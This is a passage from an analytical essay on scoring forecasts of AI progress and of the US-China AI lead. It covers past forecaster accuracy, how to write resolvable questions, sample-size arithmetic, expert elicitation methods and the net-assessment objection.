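The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has started to score forecasts about AI itself. In the summer and autumn of 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions.

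| What happened in AI | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. These errors are closer to one mistake than four, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, and a forecaster who missed it was bound to get them all wrong.

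The subject experts look better here, but that may be because specialists tend to expect faster progress in their own field, not because they have better judgement. That tendency makes their forecasts more accurate when the field moves fast. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where they were further from the truth. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

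Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

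More recent surveys show the same tendency. In late 2025 the institute asked its expert panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 hard problems, so the miss was about three problems, with GPT-5.2 solving five and the median expert expecting about two in 2026.

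The panel did somewhat better on a question about METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. In April and May 2026 the median expert forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that, before the survey closed, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast may prove far too low, but most of the year was still to come.

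Not every set of AI forecasts has erred this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects respondents didn't extend the existing trend and assumed the benchmark would stay hard.

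All of these questions asked about the best result from any country, so they are weak evidence of how well experts forecast the gap between the two. Suppose an expert expects the top American and Chinese models to score 156 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, and they actually score 161 and 155. The expert has underestimated both countries by five points but got the six-point gap right. Forecasting the gap depends on knowing what will help or hold back one country and not the other, such as a shortage of chips. An expert could be good at that and bad at predicting AI progress in general, or the reverse.

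Some questions about China have been scored, though a single one can't establish anyone's accuracy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 37 forecasters collectively gave an 81% chance of yes to *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* The question resolved as yes, which gives a Brier score of about 0.04.

### Do short questions test strategic judgement?

A critic could accept all these results and still doubt that they matter for the AI race. Researchers can score a forecast only if it is about a definite event that will be settled fairly soon. A government wants to know whether China will be the stronger AI power in 2035 and what that would mean, and someone who is good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into that.

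The Forecasting Research Institute's own data give this objection some support. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had shared a view of that risk, that would have been a reason to take the view more seriously.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournaments, makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the test rewards skill on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and share prices. Judgements about world politics have much less data to draw on, and many of the longer-range questions cannot be scored yet. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has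 a commercial reason to make this argument. The point is still fair, and it applies to people as much as to AI systems.

One reply is to break the big question into small ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this in a project called Foretell. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, CSET wrote three scenarios for AI and US-China relations, in which the two countries held a tense balance, tensions eased, or globalisation broke down. It then asked about 1,000 forecasters to predict things it could measure in the short term, such as the level of trade between the countries and the size of the US Defense Department's grants for AI research.

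The early forecasts pointed to rising tension and more military spending on AI research. This was evidence against the scenario in which tensions ease, but it was consistent with two possible outcomes, and CSET needed more data to tell which was more likely. Answers to small questions can help narrow down a big one only if they would differ between scenarios, and someone has to judge in advance whether they would.

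RAND, an American research organisation, has applied a similar approach to China's attempt to build its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. This attempt is an important part of the AI race. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares forecasts from a crowd with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Forecasts like these are closer to what a government needs than forecasts about sport, and they can eventually be checked.

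A second reply comes from the Canadian follow-up study. Intelligence reports open with a few key judgements, the conclusions that the agency most wants ministers to read. These are the closest thing in the data to broad strategic judgement, and they were as accurate as the other forecasts. But they were still specific enough to score, so they don't fully answer the objection.

If short questions can't show who has good strategic judgement, the claims of famous strategists are untested too. Someone who says that China will dominate AI in 2035 must believe something about the next two years, such as how fast Chinese chip production will grow. Getting most of those nearer predictions wrong would be a good reason to doubt the larger claim, though getting them right wouldn't prove it.

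## How can a forecast of the AI lead be written so that it can be scored?

Nobody can check a claim about 2035 for another nine years, but the person who makes it can also say what they expect by the end of 2027 and how a stranger could check whether it happened. Forecasting platforms use the term "resolution criteria" for the rules, written in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true.

### One forecast, worded badly and well

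Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The headline gives no measure of the lead, so no later event could prove it wrong.

Justin Lin's estimate of January 2026 was a real forecast, with a probability and a rough deadline. Based on the account in The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, the question would be:

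> Will a Chinese company surpass OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years?

This leaves the rivals, the deadline and the meaning of "surpass" open. A better version fixes all three:

> At 5 p.m. Eastern time on 15 January 2031, will a publicly released model from a company headquartered in mainland China score more than one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every released model from OpenAI and Anthropic? The question resolves on the scores Epoch AI shows at that moment, regardless of later revisions. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, the question is void.

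The one-point margin follows Epoch AI's own rule for ties.

This version may not match what Lin meant, since he may have had other rivals in mind or care more about research or revenue than test scores. It would be unfair to score him on wording he hadn't approved. He would also have to replace "less than 20 percent" with a single number, because the score depends on the exact figure. If a Chinese company did pull ahead, a forecast of 19% would get a Brier score of 0.66 and a forecast of 1% would get 0.98.

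Small details in a forecast's wording can decide how it is scored. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists a prediction that a Chinese lab will overtake on "a major leaderboard (e.g. LMArena / Artificial Analysis)", and the "e.g." lets someone pick the leaderboard afterwards. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) is much more precise, specifying the hour, the column of the Arena table to read, and how to treat ties.

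Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, has had two markets on whether a Chinese company would top Arena in 2026, with opposite rules for ties. The market copied in Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* counts a tie for first place as a yes, while the one copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* counts it as a no. Ties do happen on Arena, where three Claude models shared a score of 1,503 in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

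A forecast also needs a rule for which models count as Chinese. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) counted an organisation as Chinese if it was headquartered in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or had at least half its ownership or control there. But nationality can be hard to assign even with such a rule. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that Smaug-Agentic ranked fifth in coding on the LiveBench site. The American company Abacus.AI made it by fine-tuning Kimi K3, which ranked ninth. Smaug-Agentic would be American under RAND's rule, although most of its ability probably came from a model built in Beijing.

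### Six questions from one split

Suppose an expert says the AI balance will be 60-40 in favor of the United States at the end of 2027. An interviewer could instead ask for a probability on each of the following questions.

| Area | Question | Source | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Will a Chinese company's model be alone in first place at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 15 December 2027? | Arena's overall ranking | 39 points behind in November 2026 |
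| Gap between models | Will the best Chinese score be within five points of the best American one on 31 December 2027? | Epoch Capabilities Index, as shown that day | About five points when Kimi K3 came out |
| Computing power | Will at least 12% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 be in China at the end of 2027? | Epoch AI's estimates, first update after March 2028 | About 10% |
| Largest training run | Will a Chinese organisation publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ operations by 31 December 2027? | Developer's statement, or else Epoch AI's estimate | Largest known model anywhere in September 2025: 5 × 10²⁶ |
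| Adoption | Will a larger share of people use generative AI in China than in the United States? | Stanford's AI Index for 2028; void if it omits either country | United States: 28.3% |
| Physical application | Will China install at least nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2027? | International Federation of Robotics, report published in 2028 | About nine times |

Two experts who both say 60-40 might give the first question 3% and 25%, and their scores would show the difference.

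Forecast questions need thresholds that leave informed people unsure of the answer. Asking whether China will install more robots than the United States would be useless, since everyone would say yes.

A forecast question should define its measure as carefully as its threshold. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports two estimates of China's AI investment for 2026 by a team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. China would spend about one-eighth as much as the United States if only the capital spending of major technology firms is counted. If all AI-related spending is counted, China would spend $220 billion to the United States' $840 billion, or about a quarter as much. If a question asked whether China would spend at least a fifth as much as the United States without naming the measure, the answer would be no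 by the first and yes by the second.

A model's rank also depends on which leaderboard is used. In the November rankings, the best Chinese model was 22nd on Arena's overall leaderboard but ninth on Arena's leaderboard for web design and front-end programming.

The robot question is the weakest of the six as a measure of AI use. A question about driverless taxi rides would measure it more directly, but Waymo and Baidu choose when to publish their figures and what to count, so that question could easily end without an answer. The robot question is more useful because it can be scored, though a panel with time to agree on a counting rule with both companies could write a better one.

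### How many answers it takes to judge an expert

Six answers say little about an expert's calibration. Suppose an expert gives many events a 60% chance and 60% of them really do happen in the long run. A researcher wants to show that this record differs from a coin toss. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting one that does. The number of questions needed is about

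n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate the researcher wants to rule out, and p₁ is the true rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

For 60% against 50%, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the bottom is 0.1², or 0.01, so the test needs about 194 questions. With only 100 questions, the expert would need about 60 of the events to happen to pass, and would get that many only about half the time even if 60% were the correct probability.

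Bold forecasts need far fewer questions. If the expert says 90%, and the events do happen 90% of the time, ruling out a true rate of 60% takes (0.96 + 0.25)² / 0.3², or about 17 questions. The formula is rough for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 19, which is about three years at six questions a year. Telling 60% from a coin toss would take 32 years at that rate.

Both figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about one rivalry rarely are. On 12 March 2025, Metaculus asked its forecasters whether a Chinese model would finish the month above all of Anthropic's models on Arena, then asked the same about OpenAI and Google. A single strong release from DeepSeek could have settled all three. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also twice listed its question about whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three, the second time as *In the next 12 months,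 will a large language model built by*, and DeepSeek-R1 settled both.

A standard correction shows how much this matters. If ρ is the correlation between being right on any one question and being right on any other, n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 194 questions are worth fewer than ten. With ρ at 0.3 they are worth 3.3, and adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of the AI lead, so these values are only illustrations. But an expert who is wrong about chips, say, will probably be wrong about models, compute and the size of training runs at once.

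Adding questions about other countries and technologies would supply more independent evidence, but of a broader forecasting skill. Small samples also make rankings of forecasters unreliable. In a 2024 copy of the leaderboard in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, which ranks people by their Brier scores relative to others', 11 of the top 15 had answered only one question.

### Forecasts that people have already made

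The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a successor to the Foretell project at Georgetown University, drew 3,433 forecasters and scored 298 of the 409 questions it published. It has closed, leaving a read-only archive.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's most useful question for comparing the two countries is *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Forecasters judged whether U.S. and non-U.S. entities would each train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. That threshold was twice the estimate for the largest model known when the question opened. To settle the question, RAND would rely first on a developer's own statement, then on Epoch AI's estimate, and then on a decision by its team with outside experts. If RAND learned that someone had passed the threshold before the question opened, it would void the question.

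In December 2025 the crowd put the chances at 81% for an American organisation and 55% for a non-American one, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The two can add up to more than 100% because both events can happen. Rescaling them to a 60-40 split would hide that the crowd thought both were likely. The 55% would also include a French or Emirati model, so it isn't a forecast about China.

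The crowd's final forecast gave a Chinese model a 30% chance of reaching Arena's top three within a year of October 2024. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 23 January 2025, three days after its release. The forecast's Brier score is therefore 0.49, about twice as bad as the score for a 50% forecast. The 88 participants made 231 forecasts, fewer than three each on average, so many had probably stopped updating.

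Metaculus's three linked questions from March 2025 had 32 forecasters each. The crowd gave 65% in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025), which resolved yes. It gave 26.1% in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) and 25% in Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Google* (2025), and both resolved no. Metaculus publishes a baseline score, on which a 50% forecast scores zero and higher is better. The crowd scored 49.9 on the OpenAI question, 54.5 on Google and −28.7 on Anthropic. A 65% forecast of something that happened should score above zero, so Metaculus probably scored a different forecast from the 65% it displayed.

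Longer-range questions attract even fewer people. In a 2025 copy of Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025), 23 forecasters estimated how much more computation the largest training run in a non-authoritarian country would use than the largest in an authoritarian one. Their median was 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. One American model had already used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ by September 2025, so a gap that small would require the largest authoritarian run to come within a few percent of the largest non-authoritarian one. Few of the 23 may have revised their answers.

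The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its fourth and eighth surveys covered topics such as AI research, company valuations and timelines for human-level AI, but the institute doesn't mention the balance between the United States and China in its introductions to them. The panel would be a good place to add questions about that balance because it already has scored questions.

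Prediction markets cover the AI lead, but traders bet little money on it. In May 2026, Polymarket's traders gave a Chinese company an 8% chance of having Arena's best model at the end of the year, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*. No one had traded in the previous 24 hours. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed DeepSeek at 2%, with no recorded trades. It also listed two unnamed placeholder companies at 50% each without any trades, so such prices can be meaningless.

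吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported the latest market prices for which company would have October's best model. On 13 October, Google had 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI under 1%. If the prices summed to 100, all other companies, including every Chinese one, shared at most about 3.5%. On the rival exchange Kalshi, 商傳媒 found no bids in August for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu to lead LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of the year.

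| Where | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year of October 2024 | 30% | Yes |
| Metaculus | Chinese model above all Anthropic models, end of March 2025 | 65% | Yes |
| Metaculus | The same for OpenAI | 26.1% | No |
| Metaculus | The same for Google | 25% | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | American training run of 10²⁷ operations | 81% (December 2025) | Due June 2027 |
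| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Non-American training run of 10²⁷ operations | 55% (December 2025) | Due June 2027 |
| Orrery, copying Polymarket | Chinese company has Arena's best model at the end of 2026 | 8% (May 2026) | Due 31 December 2026 |

The three settled outcomes on Metaculus and the one at RAND all depended on how good DeepSeek's models were in early 2025, so they provide little more than one test.

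### Combining several experts

Structured elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, so that the loudest or most senior person doesn't decide the answer. In one version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert answers alone, sees the others' answers and reasons, discusses them, then answers again in private. The organiser averages the second answers.

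Experts who use the protocol for quantities give a range before a best guess. Asked for China's share of AI compute in 2027, an expert might give a range of 8% to 15%, a best guess of 11%, and 80% confidence that the true share will fall within the range. If the true values fall outside an expert's 80% ranges much more than one time in five, the expert is overconfident.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by accuracy. The organiser includes some questions whose answers he or she knows or will soon learn, such as last quarter's chip imports. Experts get more weight if their ranges on these questions are both reliable and narrow. Suppose one expert gives China a 10% chance of having the best model and another gives 30%. With equal weights the average is 20%, and if the first expert gets three times the weight of the second, it is 15%.

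With ten test questions, luck could easily decide who gets the larger weight, so a median of equally weighted answers is safer until the panel has a longer track record.

Written reasons also help, because other people can test them separately. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why it expects China to be three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's compute. American chips are spread across many companies, while in its scenario China begins in 2026 to gather 10% of the world's compute, out of the 15% it holds, into a single national project. Epoch AI puts China's total share at about 10%, which would leave less to gather. If China hasn't begun to pool its chips by the end of 2026, one of the reasons for the forecast will have been wrong, even if the lag is still three to six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, described in *The Longitudinal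 Expert AI Panel* (2025), study panellists' reasons as well as their predictions.

Each forecast should also list the forecaster's employer, shareholdings, and any policy they are campaigning for. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who know what is happening inside the laboratories. It is better to publish one median for all forecasters and another for those without a stake, so that readers can see whether they differ. If the groups still disagree after several years of scored questions, readers can compare their records to judge which to trust.

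### When the question breaks before the deadline

A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored close to 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics exams, so a question about whether the gap on that exam was under five points would resolve yes even if the models were far apart on harder work. The question writer can prevent this by naming a harder test in advance, to replace the first if any model scores above, say, 95%.

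Index-makers also revise old scores. Epoch AI's revisions shortened its estimate of China's lag at the end of 2025, so a question about whether the lag was under eight months would have resolved no at first and yes later. Kalshi's contract on LiveBench avoids this by using the ranking at 10 a.m. on 31 December and ignoring later changes. The answer is quick and final, but it may preserve a mistake. Waiting for a later edition is more accurate but gives people time to argue over the answer.

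Sometimes the source needed to score a forecast disappears. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, when the crowd forecast was 90%, so the predictions of its 32 forecasters went unscored. The reason was probably that President Trump revoked the executive order requiring developers to report such models that same day. Naming a second source at the start would have reduced this risk.

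Forecasts that cover unreleased models are harder to score. Inc. Russia, citing a South China Morning Post report, wrote that Tang Jie of Z.ai warned in January 2026 against judging the gap from open models alone, because American companies have many advanced systems they haven't published. A question limited to released models is easy to score, but the answer partly depends on how long companies hold models back. The writer can add a second question that later disclosures will settle, such as whether any American developer will say by the end of 2028 that on 31 December 2027 its staff were using a model at least five points above the best released one. Anthropic disclosed this kind of information about Mythos Preview, but companies disclose what suits them, and a matching question about Chinese laboratories might never resolve.

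A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a crowd gives a 70% chance that a Chinese company will complete a 10²⁸-operation training run by 2029. The US government tightens its chip rules in response, and the run never happens. The forecasters get a Brier score of 0.49, even though 70% may have been a good estimate of the chance without the new rules.

Conditional questions deal with part of this. Forecasters answer once assuming the rules stay as they are and once assuming they tighten, and the organiser scores only the version whose condition comes true. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that come close to this format. In one, policymakers tighten controls on compute and disrupt distillation, and democracies gain a commanding lead. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic wants the tighter controls, so it has an interest in making the two futures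 look very different. It also gives no probabilities for the scenarios, and adding some would let others score the forecast.

Conditional forecasts don't show what a policy does, even when they score well. Washington is more likely to tighten export controls if China is advancing quickly, so forecasters might sensibly expect a stronger China in years with tight controls, even though the controls slow it down. A government that read those forecasts as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that controls help China.

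### The objection from net assessment

Net assessment is a tradition of judging a rivalry as a whole, mostly in words. The name comes from an office the US Defense Department set up in 1973, which Andrew Marshall ran for more than 40 years. Its analysts compared the two sides' aims, habits and weaknesses as well as their forces, and tried to work out how each would respond to the other over decades. Someone from that tradition could say that the six questions above measure what is easy to count.

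RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles imagine a short race to artificial general intelligence, when the real contest is a long one to spread AI through the economy. It sets out a strategy for that longer contest. If it is right, a forecaster could answer every question about leaderboards correctly and still misjudge who is winning. JPMorganChase (2026) warns that a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos could widen the gap between the two sides "overnight". Shares of compute change slowly and would give no warning of that.

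The first complaint is a reason to change the questions. Anyone who sees the race as a marathon can write four questions on adoption and one on models. They would then have to say which kind of adoption counts, which is useful because existing surveys disagree about who is ahead. To turn JPMorganChase's worry into a question, forecasters could estimate the chance that a Chinese model will gain full control in at least ten of the 41 Chrome tasks by the end of 2027. Kimi K3 did so in none of them.

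When no dataset can settle a judgement, the organiser can ask forecasters to predict how a future panel will vote on it. For example, twenty named historians, economists and engineers could agree to meet in 2031, read the same evidence and vote on which country gained more from AI over the previous five years. This method keeps the breadth of a net assessment and still produces a score, but the vote may reflect the fashionable opinion of 2031 more than the facts.

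Defenders of net assessment have a stronger case when they argue that scoring a forecast doesn't settle what the outcome means. Foretell tied its questions to scenarios for the whole relationship, and one of those questions has resolved. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), the crowd gave a 75% chance that the share for 2021 would be above 17%. The share was between 15% and 17%, a range the crowd had given a 21% chance. The two countries' researchers therefore worked together a little less than forecasters expected, and anyone can score the crowd on that. But an analyst still had to judge in words whether this was an early sign of a lasting break or an effect of the pandemic, which had closed borders and laboratories.
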